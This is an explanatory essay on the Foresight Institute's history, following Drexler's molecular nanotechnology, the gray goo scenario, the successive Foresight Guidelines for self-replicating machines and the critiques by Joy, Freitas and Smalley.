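# The Foresight Institute's move from nanotechnology guidelines to AI safety

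## What is the Foresight Institute, and why did its founders fear nanotechnology?

The Foresight Institute is a California non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies and tries to prepare society for their effects. Christine Peterson and K. Eric Drexler founded it in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. James C. Bennett, an entrepreneur and commentator on public policy, joined them at the start and often counts as a third founder. The institute gives that title only to Peterson and Drexler, and calls Bennett a founding board member in *1989*, a retrospective on its first conference.

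The masthead of the Foresight Institute's newsletter *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) carries the motto "Preparing for future technologies" and lists Drexler as president, Peterson as secretary-treasurer and Bennett as the third director. The institute no longer names Drexler among its staff or directors. Peterson is now interim president. Bennett is still a director, and so is Allison Duettmann, whom the institute has also listed as chief executive.

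### Conferences, prizes and grants

The institute mainly brings people together and rewards research done by others. It held its first conference on nanotechnology in Palo Alto in October 1989. About 150 people attended by invitation, including researchers from MIT, IBM, DuPont and the University of Tokyo. The programme already included talks on the technology's consequences. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, spoke about controlling self-replicating systems, and the political scientist Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology responsibly.

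In 1993 the institute began awarding prizes named after the physicist Richard Feynman, who in 1959 had suggested building things by manoeuvring individual atoms. Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, won the first for modelling a molecular tool that would pull hydrogen atoms away from a structure. Two later winners, Fraser Stoddart and David Baker, went on to share Nobel Prizes in Chemistry. In 1996 the institute set up a $250,000 grand prize for the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. Nobody had claimed it when the institute wrote its history, *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, some thirty years after its founding. The institute has offered a fellowship for early-career researchers since 2017. It now also makes grants, runs more than forty online seminars a year and offers office space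 and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin.

The Foresight Institute does not run laboratories. Between 2005 and 2007 it worked with the research organisation Battelle on a technical roadmap for building with atomic precision, and three American national laboratories hosted the working groups. Anyone studying the institute's priorities therefore has to look at its meetings, money and publications.

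### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler started from the idea that the arrangement of atoms decides what a thing is. *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of the book, gives the example of soil, air and water, whose atoms, arranged differently, make up ripe strawberries (Drexler, 2023). Flint-knapping and metalworking both move enormous numbers of atoms at once, and Drexler called all such methods bulk technology. Molecular technology would handle individual atoms and molecules in a controlled way.

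Drexler had described a route to it in a 1981 technical paper. Proteins already work as molecular machines inside living cells, which proves that such machines are possible. Engineers could redesign proteins to hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions, use the resulting machines to build better ones, and after several generations build one that could make almost any structure the laws of nature permit. He called this machine an assembler. It would pick up a reactive molecular fragment, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and hold it there until a chemical bond formed, then go back for the next. At the 1989 conference he outlined a design that would position its load with a standard deviation of less than 0.04 nanometres, about a quarter of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

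At the speed Drexler assumed, a million atoms per second, a single assembler would need about 1.6 billion years to put together one gram of carbon. He therefore proposed that assemblers build more assemblers. Drexler called an assembler that can copy itself a replicator, and both the promise of cheap abundance and the worst fears in *Engines of Creation* come from this ability to self-copy.

The proposed ability to build large products in this way, atom by atom, is called molecular nanotechnology or molecular manufacturing. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is something else. In 1987 a British trade journal used the word for any product with dimensions or tolerances between 0.1 and 100 nanometres, and the United States government later based its national research programme on much the same definition. A sunscreen containing titanium dioxide particles fifty nanometres wide meets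 this definition, although nobody placed its atoms individually. Drexler considered most of what the word covered substantially unrelated to his proposal, according to notes of a conversation with him published by Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation. The dangers discussed in this section apply only to molecular nanotechnology. Nobody has yet built an assembler. Larger machines that copy themselves exist, but they work slowly and only in rather specialised surroundings, according to *More Recent Developments*, a survey of the field.

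### How one replicator becomes 68 billion

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler estimated how quickly a replicator could copy itself. He calculated that an assembler and a simple computer to direct it would need less than 150 million atoms, then raised the figure to one billion to leave a wide margin for error. If it placed one million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes, which is about as fast as some bacteria reproduce. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote the example at length in their technical survey, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

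If one such machine were placed in a bottle of chemicals and did all the building itself, it would finish 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy also starts to build, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2 to the power of *t*/1,000 after *t* seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, which produce about 68.7 billion replicators. The table extends this calculation, with masses calculated as if every atom were carbon.

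| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 10 | 1,024 | 20 trillionths of a gram |
| 10 hours | 36 | 68.7 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18.3 hours | 66 | 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38.3 hours | 138 | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | more than the Earth |

For the first ten hours there is almost nothing to see. Twenty-eight hours later the replicators outweigh the planet, on paper.

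The example assumes that every replicator always has the right molecules within reach, in a form it can use. Drexler himself pointed out that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before the end. The example also assumes that the energy supply doubles along with the population and that no copy ever fails.

Replicators would also have to get rid of the heat they produced without overheating. If, for illustration, building a kilogram of them released ten million joules, a tonne that doubled every 1,000 seconds would give off heat at a rate of ten megawatts. After 21 doublings, which would take just under six hours, the rate would be about 20 million megawatts, close to the rate at which humanity uses energy.

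The last row of the table is therefore arithmetic, not a forecast. The limits are less reassuring at the smaller scale, since bacteria face the same ones and still cover the Earth. Drexler imagined artificial replicators about the size of bacteria but tougher and able to feed on almost any organic matter. They would spread like pollen and outcompete real bacteria, and they could reduce the living world to dust within days. He called this the "gray goo problem". The replicators need not be gray or gooey. He chose the name to stress that they could prevail over living things without being superior in any way that people would value.

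### Accident, misuse and arms race

Gray goo became the best-known danger of nanotechnology, but the founders soon stopped ranking it first. In 1991, Drexler and Peterson wrote a second book on the subject, *Unbounding the Future*, with Gayle Pergamit. Its chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* discusses accidents and deliberate harm separately.

They thought an accidental runaway replicator would be easy to avoid. In the usual story, someone builds a tiny machine that eats anything, survives anywhere and copies itself, fits it with a clock that should switch it off, and then the clock fails. They compared this to wiring a house with dynamite and trusting the safety catch, when the mistake is installing the dynamite. They proposed a design rule, never to make a replicator that can run on an abundant natural compound. They thought a machine built under this rule could no more escape into the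 wild than a car could switch to running on tree sap. At the 1989 conference, Merkle had given an economic reason for thinking that manufacturers would not want to build the dangerous kind. A bacterium needs elaborate machinery to make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds from whatever it finds. A replicator in a factory would receive its parts ready-made, so the same machinery would only waste time and energy.

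The argument is good, but it depends on what manufacturers want. Someone could still deliberately build a replicator for the wild, so the authors called abuse the chief danger of nanotechnology. They expected that if anyone were free to build anything, somebody would eventually combine available devices into a dangerous replicator and release it, perhaps out of spite. Governments or armed groups might also make programmable "germs" for warfare, whether or not they could replicate.

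They worried less about terrorism in the short run. Nerve gas was easier to make than any nanomachine, and in 1991 no terrorist had even made a credible threat to destroy a city with it. That became less reassuring four years later, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed passengers on the Tokyo underground with the nerve gas sarin. Nerve gas is still easier to make than a nanomachine, but the attack showed that a small group might go to considerable technical trouble to kill strangers.

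An arms race could start without a villain of that kind. Molecular manufacturing could take a weapon from working prototype to mass production in a matter of days, so a country that fell slightly behind might have no time to catch up, and each would have reason to hurry. *Policy and Prospects*, the chapter that follows, tells a story in which Japan leads, Europe and the United States race after it, and military strategists simulate nanotechnology wars on their computers and come away shaken. The authors called the prospect of such a race "terrifying" and wanted to avoid it almost no matter what that required. They answered a clear yes to whether fallible people of goodwill could use nanotechnology safely, but only "an apprehensive maybe" to whether the world could keep the peace.

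The three dangers call for different remedies. Careful design can prevent accidents but does little to stop deliberate misuse, and rules that bind only one country's laboratories may make its government more afraid of falling behind. The institute's history also includes the fear that oppressive governments would use the technology against their own people, which is a reason against giving the state full control of it.

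### Promoting what they feared

The founders thought a ban on molecular nanotechnology would fail. They argued that commercial and military competition would bring the technology about anyway, and that a local ban would only drive the work underground or abroad, where careful people would have less influence over it. They also wanted the technology's promised benefits, above all clean, cheap production and medicine that could repair individual cells. So they set out to promote the technology and prepare for it at the same time.

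To prepare, Drexler proposed measures including sealed laboratories for risky experiments and "limited assemblers" that could make only approved products and could not copy themselves. He also wanted a large consortium to develop the core technology openly, so that countries would have no reason to suspect each other of secretly arming. He argued for having defensive systems, which he called active shields, in place before the first dangerous replicator appeared. In the 1991 book, Bennett described the political problem as how to stop the power-hungry without smothering development or creating an overbearing international regime. Starting in 1999, the institute turned some of these ideas into voluntary guidelines for developers.

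An obvious objection is that the institute brings the danger closer by giving prizes for progress towards assemblers. The reply depends on the claim that somebody will build them anyway, in which case it is better for careful people to be early. But if the field was small and needed a few enthusiasts to survive, promoting it added to the risk. Nobody has built an assembler in forty years, which shows that the technology was not imminent but does not settle whether somebody would eventually build one anyway. The institute concedes in its history that nobody could confidently predict when the technology would arrive.

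By the institute's account, warnings about gray goo kept many scientists from taking Drexler's proposal seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they thought impossible. According to the news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler published a paper in June 2004 arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he dismissed the scenario as an "obsolete distraction" from more serious concerns.

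### Two meanings of "shift"

Gray goo would be an existential risk, a term that came into use only after 2000 for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Much of today's discussion of such risks concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Drexler had already linked molecular machines with automated design in 1986, and in its history the institute names advanced nanotechnology and AGI as the two central capabilities in its picture of the future.

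The Foresight Institute may have replaced its nanotechnology work with AI safety, or it may have added AI to a nanotechnology programme that carried on much as before. If it replaced the work, its prizes, grants and meetings on molecular machines should have dwindled as those on AI grew. The institute still awards the Feynman Prizes every year and still includes molecular nanotechnology among the fields in which it makes grants. This gives some surface support to the second possibility, but a field can stay on a funder's list long after most of the money and attention have gone elsewhere.

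## What did the guidelines on self-replicating machines require?

Before the Foresight Institute funded any work on AI, its fullest plan for preventing a technological catastrophe was the Foresight Guidelines, a short set of voluntary rules for molecular nanotechnology. A small group drafted them in 1999, and the institute revised them until 2006. They deal mostly with the danger that a machine escapes and keeps copying itself. They combine engineering rules for self-replicating machines with advice on regulating the people who build them.

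### From Monterey to the first public version

Members of the institute had discussed such rules for more than a decade before twelve people met in Monterey, California, from 19 to 21 February 1999. The institute held the workshop jointly with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a Palo Alto foundation that did research towards the technology. Drexler, Peterson, Bennett and Merkle attended. So did Neil Jacobstein of the foundation, who became the guidelines' main author, and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. The other participants were Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker and Philippe Van Nedervelde. Reynolds (2003) wrote in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* that the participants came from science, defence, environmental work and law. But both host organisations wanted the technology to succeed, so the meeting was unlikely to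 recommend a ban.

The group agreed to review the draft among themselves, discuss it at the institute's meetings and then put it on the web. They had some reason to hurry. In a January 2000 talk at Stanford University, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, Jacobstein said that researchers in the field usually expected the technology in about fifteen years. The participants were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication in April 2000, when *Wired* printed an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned about self-replicating technologies, including nanotechnology, and argued that humanity might have to give up some lines of research.

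Robert Freitas reviewed the draft critically, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. The institute then invited Joy to a workshop on version 3.6 in May 2000. He suggested requiring developers to take out insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. In version 3.7, Jacobstein softened this to an insurance discount for organisations that certify their compliance. The institute released this version on 14 June 2000. In its press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the institute presented it as the start of a public discussion.

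### What the central rule forbids

Version 3.7 states the central rule: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." It is the first of seven development principles and the only one that uses the word "must". The others describe what developers "should" do or discourage practices such as letting a self-replicating manufacturing system evolve.

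The central rule would let a company fill a factory with machines that copy themselves, provided that none of them could do so in a field or a river. Locking the machines inside would not be enough, because the rule concerns what a machine can do, not where its owner keeps it. Reynolds explains that biotechnologists make the same distinction between physical containment, which keeps an organism inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which means working with organisms that could not survive outside it. The rule requires the equivalent of biological containment.

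A manufacturer would lose little by following the guidelines. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle give the example of medical devices. A device that works inside a patient doesn't need to copy itself there. A factory can make it under controlled conditions, and a doctor can inject it and remove it when it has finished working. Leaving out the copying machinery also makes the device smaller and simpler.

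It is unclear whether the wording covers a rubbish dump, which is uncontrolled but hardly natural and may contain manufactured chemicals that a replicator could use. The 2004 version deals with this better by requiring that a replicator depend on things available only where somebody deliberately provides them to make it work.

### Safeguards inside the machine

The guidelines listed several ways to meet the central rule but described each in a sentence or less, and they called for more research on all of them.

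A developer can make the machine depend on an artificial fuel, or on a "vitamin", meaning a substance it needs but can neither make nor find in nature. An escaped replicator would then starve. This is stricter than the rule in *Unbounding the Future* against running replicators on abundant natural compounds, because it rules out rare ones too. The safeguard fails if the substance becomes available outside, perhaps through a spill or because other industries start to use it. It also fails if a natural compound can substitute for the substance, or if somebody deliberately supplies it to the machine.

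A broadcast architecture keeps the blueprint out of the machine. An outside transmitter sends instructions one at a time, and the replicator carries them out. The replicator needs no computer and, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, need not even store data. If the transmitter stops, so does every machine that depends on it. Jacobstein compared this automatic off state to taking one's foot off a pedal. This protects against escape, but whoever controls the transmitter controls all the machines, and a wrong instruction reaches all of them at once. A thief who had both the machines and the instructions could set up another transmitter, though encrypting the broadcast would make that harder.

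The drafters also proposed routing control signals throughout the device so that its parts could not work separately. Otherwise, a person or an accident might separate the assembly equipment from the safety equipment. However, this routing would not stop a complete machine from misbehaving, and an engineer who understood the whole design could reconnect the parts.

A termination date is a built-in time limit that switches a machine off in case it survives longer than anyone intended. Drexler and Peterson had ridiculed reliance on such a clock in 1991. The guidelines more sensibly include it as one precaution among several, but it is weak against fast replicators even when it works. At Drexler's assumed rate of one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a machine that ran for 24 hours could double 86 times. With unlimited supplies, that would produce about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> machines before the first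 one switched off. If each copy started its own clock from zero, the population would keep growing even after that.

Reynolds mentions a limit on the number of generations, which would work better. Suppose a counter starts at ten and drops by one in both parent and copy each time the machine reproduces. One machine could then become at most 1,024 machines, however long they ran.

An audit trail is a record that a replicator keeps of its copying, which helps investigators find out where the replicator came from and who changed it. This might deter a careless company or an employee tempted to steal a design. But someone has to read the record, and by then the replicators may already have spread. A saboteur would also try to erase or forge the record.

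### A blueprint that turns to noise

Some replicators would carry their own blueprints, and errors in copying them could lead to evolution. A machine with a small error often still works, but slightly differently. If the change lets it copy itself faster or use another fuel, its descendants may become the majority. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted his theoretical design for a self-replicating machine to tolerate some mutations, so that machines could evolve greater complexity. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle explain that they wanted replicators that would not tolerate mutations, so that they could not evolve.

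Version 3.7 therefore calls for developers to encrypt any onboard blueprint so that a copying error makes it unreadable. The machine has to decode the blueprint before it can build anything. If every bit of the decoded text depends on every bit of the stored text, a single wrong bit scrambles all of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a blueprint has 10<sup>9</sup> bits and that the machine miscopies each bit with a probability of 10<sup>-10</sup>. The chance of a perfect copy is

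(1 − 10<sup>-10</sup>)<sup>10<sup>9</sup></sup> ≈ e<sup>-0.1</sup> ≈ 0.905.

About 90% of the copies are perfect, and the rest contain at least one error. Encryption makes the flawed copies inert, which could otherwise be working mutants.

The difference grows over the generations. If every mutant still worked, one unencrypted machine would become 1,024 after ten rounds of copying, and about 395 of them would carry an error. With encryption, there would be about 629 working machines, all with the original blueprint, and 66 inert ones. Encryption prevents this kind of mutation, but the encrypted population still grows by about 90% in every round, so something else has to limit the numbers.

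The developer would have to choose an encryption method that mixes the entire blueprint together, so that one wrong bit in the stored text corrupts all of the decoded text. With some common methods, one wrong bit produces only one wrong bit in the decoded text, and with others it corrupts only a short block. A replicator protected by one of these methods might lose a single component, possibly a safety component, and keep working.

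Even then, machines can pass on some errors without any change to the blueprint. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, called this "physical mutation" and gave the example of a robot arm with a construction fault that tends to build the same fault into new arms. The book also reports Peter Silcox's warning about machines that copy themselves by inspecting their own structure. A random change might disable the part that prevents evolution, and the machine's descendants would inherit that defect.

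Another reason the guidelines recommend encrypted instructions is to discourage piracy and irresponsible spread. The physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the guidelines. In comments reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he asked whether living cells had evolved some form of encryption to stop viruses from hijacking them.

Freitas and Merkle recommend using many safeguards at once to make up for the weakness of any one. If three safeguards each failed one time in a thousand, and failed independently, all three would fail together one time in a billion. This is a good argument about accidents but a poor one about sabotage, because a person who has the full design and the encryption keys can remove all three.

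### Rules for the people who build them

The drafters took their model from biotechnology. In the early 1970s some scientists feared that an experiment the biochemist Paul Berg had planned with tumour viruses and the bacterium *E. coli* might create an infectious cancer. Berg postponed it. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause in the most worrying experiments, and their colleagues generally observed it until a 1975 conference on safety rules at Asilomar, near Monterey. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, issued guidelines for the research it funded. It later relaxed them as experience showed that the early fears were exaggerated. Many private companies voluntarily kept submitting their work for review.

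Reynolds considered this the most successful control of a technology in the twentieth century. He thought professional norms could prevent misconduct that officials could not, because researchers see what happens in the next laboratory long before an inspector does. Dyson thought the nanotechnology rules "a bit too cautious" but was not very worried, because the institute could relax them later, as the NIH had done with its own.

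The Asilomar precedent supports the drafters less than they hoped. The NIH could refuse to pay for research that broke its rules, while the Foresight Institute had no such power. In the institute's press release, Jim Von Ehr, president of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, urged grant-making agencies to require a pledge of compliance before funding advanced work. The geneticists also had real experiments to consider. Lewis (2009), who maintained the institute's website, added that the scientists at Asilomar had left wider social questions aside, and concluded that their example gave no guidance on settling such questions before the technology arrives.

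Version 3.7 relies on incentives as well as goodwill. Insurers could charge less to developers who certify that they comply. Companies and governments that refuse to follow responsible rules should, if possible, find it harder to access the technology, intellectual property and markets. Accidental or deliberate misuse should lead to legal liability and, in some cases, prosecution.

The drafters said that anyone should be able to buy the products of molecular manufacturing unless access to them would endanger global security. The tools for developing the technology should go, whenever possible, only to responsible actors who had agreed to follow the guidelines. A customer could buy a very strong aircraft part without restriction, for example, but not the equipment to design a new replicator. The idea is reasonable, but the drafters did not say who would decide which actors were responsible.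 Jacobstein (2006) acknowledged in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that the same difficulty would arise between countries.

The Foresight Institute wrote in 2000 that the voluntary guidelines should eventually become specific enough to serve as the basis for law, with measures such as laboratory certificates, unannounced inspections and stiff penalties. But it wanted only as much regulation as safety required, because it feared that stricter rules would drive research underground and deprive people of the technology's benefits.

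### Why 99.99% might not be enough

The same fear led the drafters to argue against a ban. They wrote that a 100% effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but a 99.99% effective one would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded the ban. They saw reasonable arguments for and against a treaty and endorsed no specific initiative.

Reynolds developed this argument with a stricter figure, 99.999%. Rogue states that ran the few surviving projects would have a monopoly on a powerful technology, and other countries would not know how to build countermeasures. He therefore thought a ban that some projects escaped would be worse than no ban. A ban would also be hard to enforce. A secret nuclear programme needs large plants and rare materials, but much nanotechnology research needed only computers and specialised microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. Banning only assemblers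 would leave nearly all the preparatory research legal, while a broader ban would also stop much chip-making and biotechnology.

The argument assumes that the remaining 0.01% could finish the work alone. Suppose ten thousand laboratories are working on assemblers and a ban closes all but one. The remaining one would lose the published results, suppliers and trained recruits that the others provided. It might take decades longer, or never succeed. The argument is much stronger for a technology that already exists and is easy to copy than for one that nobody has yet built.

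The historical evidence is also mixed, as Jacobstein recognised in the 2006 draft. He noted that countries violated the biological weapons treaty on a massive scale from the start, but that international cooperation had partly succeeded in limiting nuclear weapons. He attributed this success to the scarcity of the raw materials, whereas molecular nanotechnology could use carbon, which is abundant.

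Voluntary rules, like a ban, would not stop everyone, since 99.99% compliance still leaves 0.01% who do not comply. The drafters preferred voluntary rules on the grounds that responsible developers could keep working and prepare defences. Freitas and Merkle, who had helped to write the guidelines, went further in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They call for national and international law to prohibit replicators that are not inherently safe, meaning those that could evolve or compete with living things for resources. The monopoly argument is weaker against this ban, because everyone could still develop the rest of the technology, including most defences.

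### The versions of 2004 and 2006

Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines in 2004 as three scorecards, for professionals, industry and governments. Users give themselves zero to five points on each item, up to a maximum of 40 for a professional or company and 55 for a government. Jacobstein had noticed that industry and government increasingly used this kind of self-assessment to control quality.

In version 4, the Foresight Institute also changed its main advice from building replicators safely to avoiding them. It adopted the view of Drexler and Phoenix's 2004 paper that manufacturing doesn't need replicators. Factories would use small specialised machines instead, and the institute compared such a machine, once removed from its factory, to a light bulb out of its socket.

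| | Version 3.7, 2000 | Version 4, 2004 | Draft version 6, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Principles and design rules | Three scorecards | Scorecards with a longer discussion |
| Replicators | Acceptable if unable to replicate in nature | Unnecessary for manufacturing; only in approved, controlled circumstances | No autonomous ones in manufacturing; controlled ones possible for medicine, monitoring and security |
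| Treaties | No initiative endorsed | None endorsed, but adding particular applications to weapons treaties may be appropriate | Much the same, with more on enforcement |
| Deliberate misuse | Liability, prosecution and restricted access | The same, with research on defensive systems | The same, with an "immune system" ready in advance |

The industry scorecard kept encryption, audit trails and dependence on special supplies or outside information, but dropped termination dates and split control paths. The list of concerns now included the effects of inhaling nanoparticles, which workers might face long before anyone built an assembler.

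In a July 2005 lecture on the guidelines, the lawyer Martine Rothblatt objected that the scorecards came with no instructions for using the scores. They have no pass mark either. A company could in principle score zero on the rule against replication in nature, previously the only absolute rule, and still get 35 out of 40. Rothblatt also noted that nearly half of the guidelines still concerned self-replication, although their authors now considered it unnecessary and unlikely. She doubted that rules could be both as specific and as few as the institute wanted.

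The 2006 draft separates autonomous replicators from non-autonomous ones. It defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build devices like itself. This excludes a machine that receives its instructions by broadcast, but includes one that carries its own instructions and could not live in the wild because it needs an artificial vitamin. The 2004 definition of a "self-replicating machine" had the same two conditions, so a broadcast-controlled machine that made copies of itself did not count as self-replicating at all.

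### Builders who ignore the rules

Built-in safeguards work only in machines whose builders choose to include them. A terrorist who wanted a replicator to spread would leave out the vitamin and the termination date. This objection is serious because the founders had called abuse rather than accident the chief danger, and Reynolds repeated that judgement in his article. He expected inherent safety to prevent accidents and to help against abuse, but he thought it could be overcome.

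Version 3.7 of the guidelines conceded much of this. It claimed to cover most of the risks of normal development and use, but to reduce the risks of abuse only as far as possible. Jacobstein was blunter in 2006, when he wrote that "a sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

They reply in part that safe designs still make an attacker's work harder. A stolen industrial replicator of the ordinary kind needs an unusual fuel and an encrypted signal, so the thief has to redesign it before it is much use as a weapon. Restricted access to development tools adds another obstacle. This is a fair answer for attackers who depend on other people's work, but not for a government with its own laboratories and engineers.

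To defend against hostile replicators, the 2006 draft proposes monitoring the environment and deploying an "immune system" that could detect and deactivate them, much like the active shields in *Engines of Creation*. Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that every defence against harmful organisms has a mechanical counterpart that should work at least as well. However, defences against organisms vary in effectiveness, since vaccination eliminated smallpox but influenza returns every year.

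The speed of replication also makes defense difficult. At Drexler's assumed rate, a single replicator with unlimited supplies would have about 1.4 milligrams of descendants after ten hours. If the defenders noticed them then and took six hours to respond, they would face more than four kilograms of replicators. They would need either a large stock of defensive machines already in place or machines that could multiply as fast as the attackers.

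Defensive machines that multiply quickly might have to break the central rule. According to the blog post *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the move away from self-replicating assemblers was largely political, and that people would still need them against malevolent replicators. Rothblatt wanted to allow some replicators in the open environment to help after disasters. She proposed a treaty organisation with exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicating machines. Member countries would share the benefits, admit its inspectors and prosecute anyone who broke its monopoly. She thought concentrating the worst risks in a few highly visible places would make them easier to control. But the organisation would hold great power, and it would still have to find builders who ignored the treaty.

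Jacobstein's draft considers a compromise in which defensive replicators are not autonomous and depend on outside control. These might satisfy the central rule and still multiply quickly where their operators supplied them. But an attacker could disable them by destroying the transmitter or cutting off the fuel, a weakness their enemies would not have.

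## Why did the guidelines lose their purpose?

The Foresight Guidelines set rules for machines that nobody had built but that researchers in the field expected within about fifteen years. Such rules are useful only if the machines are possible, will arrive fairly soon and would copy themselves in ordinary use. Critics attacked the first two assumptions in the following years, and Drexler himself gave up the third.

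### Bill Joy's warning

Joy took the machines seriously. He had spoken at the institute's first conference in 1989, but physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic components made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation* and found some of Drexler's safeguards naive. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he wrote that the breakthrough to assemblers seemed quite likely within twenty years.

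Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. The essay that made gray goo famous was also a warning about AI, because Joy thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and might replace humanity.

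Bill Joy rejected Drexler's active shields because a defensive system spread through the living world might attack it, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He saw only one realistic alternative, relinquishment, in which people would give up the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for commercial technologies and would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

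The essay had a large effect. Markoff (2000) reported on it before the magazine went on sale, and The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called it "scary stuff". Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that it introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium, according to a paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004).

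The public learned of gray goo from Joy, who wrote that it could result from a simple laboratory accident. The scenario's inventors, Drexler and Peterson, had argued nine years earlier that such an accident was easy to avoid and that deliberate abuse was the greater danger.

### How fast could replicators consume the living world?

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at Zyvex, checked Drexler's claim that replicators could destroy the living world within days. He called the process "global ecophagy" and published his calculations within weeks of Joy's essay. The programmer Hal Finney had several objections to the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that was too often about generalities.

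Freitas's estimates in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) at first look worse than Drexler's. He estimated that a replicator able to digest living matter would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them, the descendants of one machine could use up the carbon in all living things in just over two hours. Machines carried by the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes.

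Heat sets a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release 100 million joules. He put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, so converting them would release about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. The Earth can lose this extra heat only by becoming warmer. In his simplified model, a planet four degrees warmer than usual radiates about 10<sup>16</sup> watts more than it receives from the Sun. The time required is therefore

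5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules ÷ 10<sup>16</sup> watts = 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or roughly 20 months. Replicators that worked faster would make the planet hotter. If they heated it to the boiling point of water they could finish in about two weeks, but satellites would notice them long before that. Freitas concluded that fast replicators would reveal themselves by their heat and that slow ones would leave time to respond.

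The figure of 20 months is probably too long. Freitas calculated the heat as if all living matter turned into replicators, although he also calculated that it contained only enough carbon for 23% of that mass. If only the replicators' own mass is counted, the conversion could take about four and a half months with the same warming. The result also assumes that the machines waste a lot of energy as heat. Drexler thought that in theory they might release a thousand times less heat per kilogram, in which case the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water around them. Freitas knew of no design that was close to being that efficient.

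He also considered replicators that would grow somewhere other than in living matter and harm life indirectly.

| Scenario | Where the replicators grow | Speed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray plankton | On the seabed, from methane and dissolved carbon dioxide | No overall estimate | Warmer water near the seabed, before they have used a billionth of the ocean's carbon |
| Gray dust | In the air, from carbon dioxide and sunlight | About two days to block out the Sun | About 3.5 hours between the first measurable dimming and darkness |
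| Gray lichens | On land, from rock and sunlight | At least 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things | Regular sampling of soil and rock |

Gray dust leaves the least time to respond. Freitas proposed removing it with tiny machines carrying fine nets, dropped from a million sites with 88 kilograms at each. They could sweep the atmosphere in about a day, but somebody would have to build and position them beforehand. He recognised that a careful attacker would let the replicators multiply unnoticed before starting the destruction. His recommendations included watching the Earth with infrared satellites, long-term research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves.

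Freitas made a good case that gray goo would be slower and more visible than Drexler had suggested. He was less reassuring about whether anyone could stop it, since the defences he described require molecular nanotechnology about as advanced as the attacker's. Joy was not persuaded, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that he complained to Freitas in late 2000 about the dangers of any such defensive shield.

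### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Both men assumed that somebody could build an assembler, but the chemist Richard Smalley of Rice University denied it. Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and he was a leading advocate of a national programme in nanoscale research. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), a Scientific American article, he asked how soon people would see the tiny robots that Drexler imagined and wrote, "The simple answer is never."

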